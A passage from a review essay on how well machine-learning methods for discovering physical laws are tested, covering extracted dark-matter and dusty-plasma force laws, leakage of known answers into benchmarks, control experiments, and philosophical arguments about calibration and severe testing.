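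This seems the right way to judge the transformers as well. A transformer that learns ellipses can describe planets on undisturbed orbits, but it hasn't found a law that also covers other motions. The difference would show up if something knocked a planet onto a new orbit. After two steps, a network with a context of two positions would have only new data, while one with a context of 100 would still have 98 positions from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to do better on motions unlike its training data, but they report no test of this.

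## Applying tested methods to laws nobody knew

In the tests so far, researchers could compare the result with a known law. A few groups have taken a method that had recovered known laws and applied it to data whose law nobody knew, so they needed another way to check the answer.

### A formula for dark matter

The best-known attempt, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), came from the group whose graph networks had recovered simple force laws in 2019. The group first trained networks on simulated particles with known forces, then fitted formulas to the messages that the networks computed for each pair of particles. They compared four ways of training the networks. The table shows which force laws PySR recovered; the results were the same in two and three dimensions.

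| Messages between particles | Charges | 1/r force | 1/r² force | Springs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no restriction | no | no | no | no |
| As many numbers as space has dimensions | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 numbers, penalty on large values | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 numbers, penalty on information | no | yes | no | yes |

The version with a perfect score requires knowing how many numbers are needed to describe an interaction, which nobody knew for dark matter. Cranmer and colleagues therefore used the version that penalises large values, which had failed on charged particles. That failure could not be seen from its predictions. In three dimensions, it predicted the charged particles' accelerations more accurately than any other version, even though its messages had almost no relation to the true force (R² of 0.002). The messages for dark matter could not be checked in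 the same way because the true force was unknown.

The new problem concerned halos, the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. The data were 215,854 halos from one simulation of the universe. For each halo, the network had to predict the overdensity $\delta$, which is how far the density of matter there exceeds the average, as a fraction of the average. It received the positions, velocities and masses of the halo and its neighbours. After training, only one of the 100 numbers in each message still varied noticeably, so the network had reduced each neighbour's influence to a single number. The extracted formula is

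$$\delta_i = A + \frac{S_i}{B + K M_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j\neq i} \frac{M_j + D}{(k\, r_{ij})^{n} + E},$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass, $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos, $S_i$ adds up the influence of the neighbours, and the other letters are fitted constants.

The first extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-made formula and 0.421 for always guessing the same value. A second extracted formula, which used velocities instead of masses, had an error of 0.120, about the same as the hand-made one. It could be useful because astronomers can observe velocities more directly than masses.

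The new formula is more like the hand-made one than it looks. The hand-made formula adds up the masses of all neighbours within 20 distance units (about 60 million light years) and ignores the rest. In the new one, the fitted exponent $n$ is 20.3, so a neighbour's influence drops very abruptly with distance. At four fifths of the distance where it falls to half, the influence is still 99 percent, and at six fifths it is only 2 percent. So the network had more or less learned a cutoff, but with a fitted radius. Cranmer and colleagues chose the radius of 20 for the hand-made formula rather than fitting it, and they don't report how well that formula does with the best radius. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the radius.

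The formulas also differ in how they use the halo's own mass. With the same neighbours, the hand-made formula gives a heavier halo a higher overdensity, while the new formula gives it a lower one. Cranmer and colleagues say the new formula makes physical sense, but leave a detailed interpretation to a later study.

Their best check was to remove the halos with $\delta$ above 1, a fifth of the total, and repeat the whole procedure. This produced a formula of the same form, with nearly the same constants. The formula's error was 0.089 on the removed halos, compared with 0.081 on the halos used for fitting, while the network's error more than doubled, from 0.063 to 0.142. This is good evidence, independent of the earlier rediscoveries, that the formula captures a real regularity in the simulation. But the removed halos came from the same simulated universe, so the check can't show whether the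 formula holds in other simulated universes or in the real one.

Nobody appears to have published such a test since. SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a software demonstration, reproduces the 2020 method only for the forces between particles, whose laws were already known, and not for the new law.

### Forces in a dusty plasma

A dusty plasma is an ionised gas with charged dust floating in it. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) inferred the forces between the dust particles from laboratory recordings. (This is a different Yu from the one behind EpiCompass.) PNAS published the study in 2025.

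They suspended plastic spheres, roughly a hundredth of a millimetre wide, in argon plasma above a metal electrode. A sheet of laser light swept up and down while a high-speed camera took pictures, which gave every particle's three-dimensional position 200 times a second. One of the five experiments followed 15 particles for 49 seconds.

The particles carry negative charge and mostly repel each other. But ions stream down past them and gather below each particle in a wake of positive charge. The wake attracts a particle underneath, while the lower particle still repels the upper one. The two forces are therefore non-reciprocal, meaning they aren't equal and opposite. The design that Lemos and colleagues used for gravity couldn't represent such forces, because it had Newton's third law built in.

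Yu and colleagues kept Newton's second law but dropped the third. Their model gives the horizontal acceleration of particle $i$ as

$$\ddot{\vec\rho}_i = \sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij}\,\hat\rho_{ij} + \vec f_i^{\,\text{env}} - \gamma_i\,\dot{\vec\rho}_i,$$

where $\vec\rho_i$ is the particle's horizontal position and $\hat\rho_{ij}$ points along the line between two particles. Three neural networks, trained together, supply the force between particles, the force from the surroundings and the drag from the gas. The force between particles may depend on their horizontal distance and on the height of each one. The model also needs to tell the particles apart, and since their masses were unknown, Yu and colleagues used each particle's average height. Heavier particles float lower.

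Working out this structure took more than a year of weekly meetings, according to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025). In the same article, Ilya Nemenman, a senior author of the study, says that the team can describe the forces "with an accuracy of more than 99%". This overstates the accuracy, because the model's R² was above 0.99 on data it had not trained on, which means a typical error below 10 percent, according to the paper's supplement. The score also measures only the total acceleration, so errors in two of the forces could cancel.

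### Weighing the particles twice

To check the separate forces, Yu and colleagues calculated each particle's mass in two ways, one of which used the forces between particles. When two particles are at the same height, their wakes should affect them equally and the forces should be equal and opposite, so the resulting accelerations differ in size only because the masses differ. For one pair, the two learned curves matched when one was multiplied by 2.6, so one particle was 2.6 times as heavy as the other.

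The other way was to calculate the mass from the drag. An established law for thin gases gives a sphere's diameter from its drag coefficient and the gas pressure, and the sphere's diameter and density give its mass. The two estimates agreed closely.

This check is strong because a model that had confused drag with repulsion would be unlikely to pass it. It is slightly less independent than it sounds, because the forces between particles depend on charge and mass only through the ratio $q_iq_j/m_i$, which dividing every mass by four and every charge by two leaves unchanged. Yu and colleagues fixed the overall scale by setting the average mass of one group of particles to the manufacturer's figure of 1.65 billionths of a gram, so the forces between particles confirm only the relative masses.

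The laboratory had checked a model against a second measurement before. In *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas*, Yu, Cho and Burton (2022) trained a different kind of model on simulated particles and applied it to real ones. They then disturbed the real particles and measured how the particles settled back, which gave many of the same parameters without the model. Judged against these measurements, the model was as accurate on real particles as on simulated ones.

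### Two textbook assumptions that failed

Yu and colleagues used the masses and charges of individual particles to test two common assumptions. The first is that a particle's charge is proportional to its diameter, and so to the cube root of its mass. They fitted $q \propto m^p$ and found that $p$ rose with gas pressure, from 0.30 to 0.80, whereas the standard theory gives 1/3. A particle twice as wide as another, and so eight times as heavy, should carry twice the charge, but with $p = 0.80$ it carries more than five times the charge.

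The second assumption is that the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the repulsion, depends only on the plasma. But the fitted value varied almost threefold between pairs and was longer for larger particles. Yu and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because their formula for the repulsion has no term for the wakes, so the fitted length probably includes some of the wakes' effect. An earlier experiment had also reported that the screening length grows with particle size.

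Both results come from the same fit, in which a larger charge can partly compensate for a shorter screening length, so the method itself might have produced the deviations. To check, Yu and colleagues simulated 15 particles that obeyed both textbook assumptions, with wakes, realistic measurement errors and forces like those in the experiment, and ran the same analysis on them.

| | True value in simulation | Recovered from simulation | Found in experiments |
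|---|---|---|---|
| Charge exponent $p$ | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Screening length | 0.80 mm for all pairs | 0.48 to 0.52 mm | varies almost threefold |

The screening length came out too short, as expected with wakes, but it hardly varied between pairs. The exponent was nearly right.

This simulation is also a known-answer test, and it is more useful here than recovering gravity would have been. Yu and colleagues used it to check whether their method would report a deviation when there was none, under conditions close to those of the experiment. They support their findings with this simulation, the two mass estimates and the accuracy on new data, rather than with the rediscovery of a famous law.

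It still leaves the new exponents unexplained. The effect grows with pressure, which suggests that collisions between ions and gas atoms cause it, but according to Yu and colleagues these should push the exponent below 1/3. The result is also more of a measurement than a law, because no program searched for a formula and the paper doesn't describe how the exponent depends on pressure beyond the five experiments.

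In an earlier conference abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, Yu, Burton and colleagues announced "a new scaling law" in which charge is proportional to mass to the power of 0.74. The later paper replaced this single exponent with the range that depends on pressure. Eureqa had a similar problem when it found conservation of angular momentum in fast swings of the double pendulum. In both cases, data from a wider range of conditions showed that the first formula wasn't general, without anyone needing to know the right answer.

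### A new experiment on melting clusters

The same laboratory has since found evidence for non-reciprocal forces that doesn't depend on a neural network. In *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters*, Shu, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed clusters of 2 to 18 particles that rotated in an orderly pattern, suddenly broke into gas-like motion and then settled again.

If the forces between identical particles were equal and opposite, they would cancel and couldn't push the cluster as a whole. In the three-particle cluster, the centre of mass bobbed up and down about 14.6 times per second. It also had a weaker oscillation at about half that rate, close to the rate at which the cluster expanded and contracted. Simulations reproduced the weaker oscillation when the particles had wakes, but not when the forces were equal and opposite. Without wakes, melting also required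 unrealistically strong random noise.

The experiment supports the earlier study's finding that forces between dust particles are non-reciprocal, which was the part least in doubt because other groups had already measured such forces. It doesn't test the disputed exponents or screening lengths. Shu and colleagues cite the learned force, but their simulations use nearly identical particles and a hand-made wake, which is a cloud of positive charge at a fixed distance below each particle. They also mention that a particle may lose charge inside another's wake. Neither their simulations nor the control simulation of Yu and colleagues includes this effect, so it could still bias the inferred charges.

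The study of the learned forces won one of the six Cozzarelli Prizes that PNAS awards each year, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026). The prize shows that the journal's editors thought highly of the study, but a measurement of the charge exponent by another laboratory would be better evidence that the finding is correct.

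### Turbulence and quantum simulators

Some researchers still present a rediscovery as the main evidence for a new method. In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) describe a program that builds a law as a chain of simpler formulas, and they show it retracing the route from Kepler's third law to Newton's law of gravitation. They then apply it to turbulent convection, flow in a pipe and the effect of lasers on metal, and report that it improves on classical scaling theories. When the correct law is unknown, a new formula can at least be compared with the best existing one.

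Deriving Newton's law of gravitation from Kepler's law is weak evidence about whether the method suits turbulence. For a circular orbit, the derivation takes one line of algebra, and physicists know in advance that Kepler's law is a useful intermediate step. In turbulence, nobody knows in advance which simple formulas are worth building on.

Tested methods can also fail together, as five did on the quantum simulator data that Cybiński and colleagues analysed. Two of the five, learning by confusion and principal component analysis, had earlier located the transition in the Ising model. The error was detectable because physicists had calculated the transition time for arrays of similar size, and because the formula from TetrisCNN depended only on the average spin, which doesn't distinguish a checkerboard state from a disordered one.

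## How the known answer enters the test

People who run a known-answer test know what the method should return, and this knowledge can help the method without anyone intending it. Leakage is any route by which knowledge of the right answer enters the test.

The table shows the routes by which the known answer entered the test in the main cases. Each entry is something that favoured the known answer, whether or not the researchers disclosed it, and a dash means nothing specific stands out. All these tests compare the finished result with the known law, so the last column has an entry only where people used judgement or prior knowledge to select or recognise the result.

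| Case | Variables | Preprocessing | Architecture | Loss or score | Formula library | Training data | Judgement of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | Only relevant columns | Sines computed in advance | – | Noise margin set for each law | Products and ratios | Some invented to fit the law | One working setting is enough |
| Eureqa | Angles and angular velocities | Motion projected onto the plane of swing | – | Sign chosen by type of law | Includes sine and cosine | Fast and slow swings combined | Final formula chosen by inspection |
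| AI Feynman | Only relevant columns, with units | – | Tests for symmetry and separability | Tolerance tuned on the test equations | Textbook functions | Computed from the law, no noise | – |
| SciNet | Direction of the sun | – | Two latent numbers, fixed weekly steps | – | – | Circular orbits | Known angles needed to read the result |
| AI-Newton | Positions and spring lengths | – | Templates that fit mass and energy | Conserved quantities become concepts | Gradient operator | Simulated Newtonian mechanics | Known laws picked out of about 50 |
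| Siamese network | Positions and velocities | – | – | – | 1/r added to find energy | Angular momentum held fixed to find energy | Known quantities needed to read the result |
| Ising classifier | – | – | – | – | – | Labels based on the true transition temperature | Magnetisation needed to read the result |
| Graph network for gravity | Distance added for PySR | Logarithms | Newton's second and third laws | – | Four arithmetic operations | Orbits computed with gravity | – |
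| Transformer of Vafa and colleagues | True masses and distance given to PySR | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Transformer of Liu and colleagues | – | – | Context cut to two positions | – | – | Same mass for every sun | Probe aimed at the force |
| Language models on NewtonBench | Relevant variables named | – | – | – | – | Texts that probably contain the original laws | – |

The entries differ greatly in how much of the known answer they reveal. Labels based on the transition temperature contain the number that the Ising test is meant to recover, while logarithms suit any power law, not just the inverse square.

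Nine of the 11 cases had help with the variables, and *DiscoverPhysics* notes that recent interactive tests for language models typically supply them too.

### Leakage through the research process

Some routes don't appear in the description of a method because they depend on how the researchers worked.

One way the known answer can enter the test is through the decision to stop the search. Eureqa stopped once its formulas reached what Schmidt and Lipson call "a desired level of accuracy". Someone who knows the law can work out how accurate it should be on the data and stop there. Someone who doesn't will find it hard to tell whether a formula with a given accuracy is exact or just a good approximation. AI Feynman's search through short formulas stops when the error falls below 0.00001, which makes sense only for data computed from an exact formula, because the search would never reach that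 level on measurements with an error of 1 percent.

Researchers can also adjust a method until it recovers the law. In their supplement, Schmidt and Lipson say that approximate laws for the double pendulum "mask" the exact ones, and that they overcame this by balancing the data from fast and slow swings. They could call the first formula a mask because they knew the energy was the better answer. (A physicist without that knowledge might have reached the same point by testing the formula on slow swings.)

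The known answers enter the test more clearly in *AI Feynman*. Its program treats a symmetry as real if applying it to the inputs changes the network's output by less than seven times the network's typical error. Udrescu and Tegmark chose seven by experiment because it gave roughly the best results on the 100 equations.

Not all selection leaks the known answer, though. Lemos and colleagues restarted any training run that ended with a validation loss above 0.5, whereas good runs reached about 0.05. This rule uses only prediction error, so it would work equally well for an unknown law.

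Selective reporting can make a weak method look reliable. If a method recovers 30 percent of laws, a researcher who tries it on 20 will recover about six. If the researcher reports only those six, the method will appear to recover every law. Schaffer's test of BACON on 100 new cases addressed this problem.

Repeated development on one benchmark has a similar effect even if everyone reports every result. Suppose 20 versions of a program would each solve 70 percent of equations in the long run, and chance decides which of 100 equations each version solves. Their scores then have a standard deviation of

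$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 4.6,$$

and the best of the 20 will score about 79 on average, although no version is better than the others. Real versions of a program tend to solve the same equations, so the effect would be smaller in practice.

The usual remedy is to use new test problems, but they don't stay new. For example, the 20 harder equations that Udrescu and Tegmark held back are now part of the standard set. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead use a repeatable process to collect laws from newly published papers. Known answers can also leak into the test when a program improves its own tools. *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) checks such tools for leakage and blocks overlap between the training data and the benchmark.

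### How much is left to find

A simple count shows how much of a law the built-in assumptions can supply. Suppose a program knows that the force between two bodies has the form

$$F = C\,m_1^a\,m_2^b\,r^c,$$

where $C$ is a constant and each exponent is a whole number from −3 to 3. There are seven options for each exponent and so $7^3 = 343$ candidates. Choosing one takes $\log_2 343 \approx 8.4$ bits, which means that nine yes-or-no questions are enough.

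Further assumptions reduce the number of candidates. Newton's third law requires the force to stay the same when the masses swap places, so $a = b$ and 49 candidates remain (5.6 bits). If the data also show that a body's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass, then $a = 1$, and only the seven possible exponents of the distance remain (2.8 bits).

Assuming that $C$ has the units of $G$ removes even more candidates. Matching kilograms gives $a + b = 2$ and matching metres gives $c = -2$, which leaves five of the 343. The third law then leaves only the inverse-square law, so the data are needed only for the value of the constant.

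Now suppose the program may build any formula from $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$ using addition, multiplication, division, sines and exponentials. Let $N_n$ be the number of formulas with $n$ symbols, so $N_1 = 3$. A longer formula either applies one of the two functions to a shorter formula or joins two shorter ones with one of the three operations:

$$N_n = 2N_{n-1} + 3\sum_{i=1}^{n-2} N_i\,N_{n-1-i}.$$

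Newton's formula without its constant has seven symbols. There are 55,299 formulas with up to seven symbols, so specifying one takes 15.8 bits. There are about 117 million with up to 11 symbols, which takes 26.8 bits. These numbers are somewhat too high because they count $m_1 \times m_2$ and $m_2 \times m_1$ separately. Even so, a program that finds the law among these formulas has ruled out far more alternatives than one that only had to choose three exponents.

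Schmidt and Lipson estimate that Eureqa searched a space of about $10^{108}$ formulas, or about 359 bits. Its formula library therefore provided very little information about the known law, and most of the help came from the variables, the score and the choice of recordings.

### Controls

The most direct way to check how much an assumption mattered is to remove it and repeat the test. Nemenman (2020), in *AI theorist?*, a commentary on AI Feynman, objects that the program needed the units of $G$ to find the law of gravitation, although Newton didn't know them. But *AI Feynman* reports that the program also found this law without dimensional analysis. Nemenman also points out that Newton had to introduce the constant, whereas the program received it as a column of data, and this objection still stands.

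Schmidt and Lipson removed the sine and cosine from Eureqa's library, and Li and colleagues repeated SciNet's test without the fixed weekly steps. When Lemos and colleagues removed Newton's second law in their workshop paper, they no longer recovered the law of gravitation. In the main text of their later paper, they report no run with any of the assumptions removed.

Altering the law tests whether a solver relies on memory. NewtonBench and Zhang's parallel worlds do this, and Zhao and colleagues also compare original and altered laws directly. They pair 20 classical laws with altered versions that have the same inputs and allow the same experiments. With data from four preset experiments, nine language models found the exact original law in 58.6 percent of attempts on average and never found the altered one. For laws from papers published after the models' reported knowledge cutoffs, the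 averages were 21.3 percent for the originals and 8.9 percent for the altered versions. Four experiments seldom determine a formula by themselves, so much of the success on the classical laws probably came from memory. The altered laws may also be harder, since some contain extra terms.

Another way to measure recall is to withhold the data. Huang and colleagues described only the input and output variables of their 118 problems and asked each of 14 models for each formula five times. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three answers matched. All 14 models recalled the formulas for 11 problems, and no model recalled the formulas for another 46.

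Their test with altered laws also shows why partial scores need to be compared with a baseline. A submission gets half marks for the published formula without the newly added terms, so a model could score 50 percent by repeating published formulas. Ten of the 14 models scored below 51 percent. This doesn't prove that they relied on memory, because a mix of full successes and failures can give the same average. *A-SR* (2026) adds that altered equations may still contain recognisable pieces of the originals.

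Adding irrelevant variables is another control. In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), Matsubara and colleagues added one to three random columns to each of 120 SRSD data sets. In the power-law example, three extra columns would add three exponents to determine, raising the number of candidates from 343 to 117,649 and doubling the information needed to pick one to 16.8 bits. However, random columns are fairly easy to reject, whereas irrelevant measurements in a real experiment often correlate with relevant ones, as a planet's temperature does with its distance from the sun.

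For neural networks, an important control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues introduced a version of this control for methods that highlight the parts of an image a network relies on. Some methods gave similar pictures even after the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, so those pictures can't reveal much about what the network learned. Among the physics studies, Bao compared trained and untrained networks when searching for a pendulum's energy, and Vafa and colleagues made the same comparison for Othello but not for orbits.

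A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. A probe that predicts random labels well must have memorised them. The difference between the scores on the real and random tasks is a better guide to what the network encodes than the real score alone. For orbits, an experimenter could give each coordinate bin a random number and compare a probe's score on that number with a probe's score on the force. None of the orbit studies appears to have done this. Internò and colleagues instead used a probe on the raw positions as their baseline.

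Researchers can reduce leakage when judging success by fixing the criterion beforehand. *AI Feynman* defines a correct answer by an algebraic rule, Zhang set the pass criteria before the trials, and Huang and colleagues fixed their checklist for scientific validity in advance.

Blind judging would go further. A judge who doesn't know the law could choose among the ten formulas from a Eureqa run, or a judge could score answers without knowing which system wrote them. None of the cases in the table appears to have used blind judging. In some recent tests of language models, the judge is related to the models under test. Yu and colleagues used a Gemini model to judge other Gemini models on NewtonBench, and Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as both a test subject and the judge. This is a minor problem when the judge only checks whether two formulas are equivalent, but it matters more when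 the judge evaluates written explanations.

### Whether built-in physics is legitimate

Critics argue that supplied structure can leave a program with little to discover. Chalmers and colleagues made this argument about BACON's columns, and Hillar and Sommer made it about the mechanics in Eureqa's score. Lemos and colleagues reply that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions. For example, an equation of motion requires concepts of space and time, and laws like Hooke's law for springs require a framework such as classical mechanics. Wetzel and colleagues go further and call basic physical principles essential for making machine learning in physics easier to interpret.

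The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hillar and Sommer accept the use of physics in a score and propose scores built directly from the equations of mechanics. They object to the claim that Eureqa's score contained no physics.

Nemenman calls the use of symmetry the "real golden nugget" of AI Feynman, but points out that physicists already know their intuitions hold for textbook equations. Biological data may have no such symmetries, and Nemenman considers it an open problem which assumptions should replace them.

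A reasonable way to judge an assumption is to ask whether a physicist who didn't know the law would have had grounds for it. Someone studying a new force can reasonably assume that it doesn't depend on which way the laboratory faces. But they would have no reason to take the sines of the angles first, and they couldn't label snapshots by a transition temperature they didn't know.

Whether researchers can use prior knowledge also depends on what they claim to have found. They can assume Newton's second law when looking for an unknown force, but they can't build it into a program that is supposed to discover mechanics from scratch.

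Even well-founded assumptions can be wrong for a new problem, as Newton's third law would have been for the dusty plasma. AI Feynman is safer in this respect because it checks whether a symmetry holds in the data before using it.

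## What success or failure on known laws implies for unknown ones

Long before anyone extracted laws from neural networks, physicists usually tested a new instrument on something familiar before deciding whether to trust it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, a device that separates light by wavelength. Hydrogen emits light at a well-known set of wavelengths, the Balmer series. If the spectrometer reproduces the series, physicists have more reason to believe its readings for an unfamiliar substance, and if it doesn't, they have good reason to question them. The philosopher Allan Franklin counts this kind of check, called calibration, among the strategies that justify belief in an experimental result, though none of them guarantees that the result is right.

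Testing a discovery method on known laws is a form of calibration, but it is less informative than calibrating a spectrometer on known spectral lines. The visible Balmer lines of hydrogen lie between about 410 and 656 nanometres, and a spectrometer calibrated on them can be expected to treat a line at 500 nanometres much like the hydrogen line at 486. Laws of nature have no comparable scale that would place an unknown law of turbulence between known ones such as gravity and the law of a spring.

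### Whether the known law is a good stand-in

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that calibration can settle whether an instrument works. In *Changing Order* (1985), he describes the "experimenters' regress", in which researchers studying a new phenomenon can't be sure a result is correct without knowing that the instrument is good, and can't be sure of the instrument without knowing that its results are correct.

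Collins's main example is Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, which six other experiments failed to confirm. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them in the data, but Weber's method of analysis could not find such pulses. Collins argues that this didn't have to end the dispute, because Weber could have denied that the pulses were a fair imitation of gravitational waves.

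Franklin replies that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result. Weber had admitted a programming error that produced false signals, and had reported matching signals from two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart. Collins denies having called the critics irrational. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that the case is not at all typical of physics experiments. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, finds that calibration and measurement are closely intertwined even at the collider, but argues that this doesn't revive the regress.

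A known-answer test avoids part of the circle, since everyone agrees on the right formula for gravity. It doesn't answer Collins's question of whether the imitation signal is enough like the real one. Franklin's reply helps less here because that doubt is normal in law extraction, where a researcher can't be certain how closely an unknown law resembles gravity.

Some stand-ins are still better than others. Yu and colleagues tested their method on simulated particles with realistic measurement errors and forces similar to those in a dusty plasma before reporting unexpected forces in a real one. Planetary orbits would have been a much worse stand-in, because orbital data have hardly any noise and gravitational forces, unlike those between the dust particles, are equal and opposite.

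Particle physicists and cosmologists routinely use simulations in this way. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, describe running an entire analysis on simulated data, where the researchers know the true conditions. They consider this a crucial advantage, but warn that an inaccurate simulation can bias every later step and lead to false discoveries. For example, a classifier may learn to rely on quirks of the detector instead of the physics, and a simulation without those quirks would not expose the problem. A good stand-in therefore has to reproduce the flaws of the real data as well as the expected law.

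### How much a pass is worth

Even with a good stand-in, a pass means little if bad methods pass too. The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes this the central requirement for evidence. In *Severe Testing*, she holds that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed so well if it were false (Mayo, 2025).

Passing the test meets Mayo's first condition for the claim that a discovery method is reliable. Whether it meets the second depends on how many unreliable methods would also pass. If 80 percent would, a false claim would fail only 20 percent of the time, and the second condition is not met. If only 10 percent would, a false claim would fail 90 percent of the time, and the test is fairly severe.

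Severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Estimating the probability takes Bayes' theorem, which is not Mayo's method, and a prior, the probability one gives the claim before the test. If the prior is 0.3 and a reliable method passes 95 percent of the time, the probability of reliability after a pass is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.95}{0.3\times0.95+0.7\times q},$$

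where $q$ is the share of unreliable methods that pass. The table gives the results for both values of $q$, along with the probability after a failure.

| Unreliable methods that pass | Probability of reliability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.02 |

Passing the easy test raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.34, so a pass is very weak evidence in favor of a method. Failing it lowers the probability to 0.10, so an easy test can still help rule methods out.

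The figures are invented, but researchers can estimate $q$ by running crude methods on the same test. For example, Schaffer's program, which only checked six common relations, slightly outscored a pared-down BACON on the same cases, so success there was weak evidence for BACON's search rules. Untrained networks provide a similar baseline for linear probes.

Leakage raises $q$ because a poor method can recover the rest of a law when the variables, the settings or the scoring already contain most of it. A rediscovery made with a lot of supplied structure may be a real result and still provide little evidence of whether the method would work without that structure.

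### When developers adjust a method to the known law

Developers usually adjust a method while testing it, and experimenters do the same with instruments. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo was looking for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge, and at first measured a continuous range of charges. After Morpurgo moved two plates in the apparatus further apart, it gave only whole multiples of the electron's charge, as many earlier experiments had. Franklin thinks no one could trust the apparatus in a search for fractional charges until it gave this result.

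The same habit can also mislead. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in their measurement of the electron's magnetism when they got 1, the value their theory predicted. Later measurements settled on about 2.

Philosophers call the underlying problem prediction versus accommodation. A theory accommodates an observation if someone used the observation to build the theory, and predicts it otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another announces all 100 results in advance, including heads for the last, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Only the second person has given us a reason to believe the forecast for the last toss, because guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is so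 improbable that this person very likely has a reliable method.

A program that returns Newton's law without help is probably better evidence that its method could find an unknown law than a language model that has read Newton's law, or a program whose developers adjusted it until the law came out.

John Worrall's account explains what the adjusted program's success can still support. He divides a theory into a core and adjustable parts. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can work it out from the pattern the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern then supports the wave theory with this particular wavelength, but only if there is independent evidence that light is a wave.

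BACON's developers chose its noise margins to suit each data set, so its successes add little evidence that its rules find laws. If we already have reason to think the rules do, the successes show which margin suits which data.

Worrall also accepts that a theory gains stronger support if it predicts new data after its adjustable parts have been fixed with other data. The closest parallel is AI Feynman's test on 20 new equations after its developers had fixed the settings.

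Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober locate the danger in overfitting, which means fitting the random errors in the data along with the real pattern. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it doesn't guard against this risk. One safeguard is the Akaike score,

$$\log(\text{probability of the data under the best-fitting version}) - k,$$

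where $k$ is the number of adjustable constants. Heeffer's quadratic and Kepler's third law fit BACON's three imaginary planets equally well, but with three constants against one, so Kepler's law scores two points higher. If one can calculate such scores for two theories, Hitchcock and Sober see no further significance in how people arrived at them.

The score is a weaker safeguard when the program also chooses the form of the equation, because it penalizes the constants in the final formula but not the millions of other formulas the program tried. New data are a better safeguard in that case.

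Mayo also rejects a general ban on using the same data twice. If someone computes a class's average exam score from the students' scores, the resulting claim is guaranteed to fit the data, but it could hardly be false. *Model-Selection Theory* (2018) likewise uses an example from climate science to argue that the ban is too crude.

These arguments give more reason to trust an extracted formula than to trust the method that produced it. A physicist can check the formula on new measurements, however it was found. But a known-answer test is meant to show whether the method would find other laws, so how it found this one matters a great deal.

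### Twenty successes in twenty

Suppose a method passes 20 severe tests in a row without any adjustment. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of 20 successes is $(1-p)^{20}$. The highest failure rate that 95 percent confidence allows makes this chance equal to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139.$$

A perfect record on 20 laws is therefore compatible with a long-run failure rate of up to nearly 14 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 299 successes without a failure. AI Feynman solved 18 of its 20 new equations, which by the same reasoning allows a failure rate of up to about 28 percent.

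The calculation assumes that the 20 laws are independent random draws from a pool, and the limit applies only to other problems from that pool. Twenty formulas that all multiply and divide powers of the variables test nearly the same skill.

Textbook laws are the ones that people managed to find, and most have formulas short enough to teach. Their variables already have names because earlier physicists worked out which quantities mattered. If an unknown law had a short formula and variables that were already named, physicists might well have found it by now.

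This selection could make a method look far better than it is. Imagine a program that finds 95 percent of laws with short formulas but only 10 percent of laws with long ones. If 95 percent of textbook laws are short, the program will recover about 91 percent of them. If only 10 percent of undiscovered laws are short, because people have already found most of the others, it will find about 19 percent of them. Nobody knows the real proportions, and tests on textbook laws can't reveal them.

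In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance on one data set and one learning problem, and that broader scientific conclusions need further assumptions. Duede (2022) goes further and argues that past reliability alone, whether of deep learning in general or of a specific model, can't justify relying on such models in science. That seems too strict for new problems that closely resemble the old ones, but an unknown law may not resemble the known laws at all.

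### When several laws fit the data

A known-answer test can also go wrong because its data don't determine the answer. The question of whether the available observations could, even in principle, tell the true law from its rivals is one of identifiability. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, explain it with two laws of attraction. (This is Jun Liu, not the Liu who studied transformers on orbits.) In suitable units, the acceleration towards the centre at distance $r$ is

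$$\frac{1}{r^2}\ \text{ under inverse-square attraction,}\qquad r\ \text{ under linear attraction.}$$

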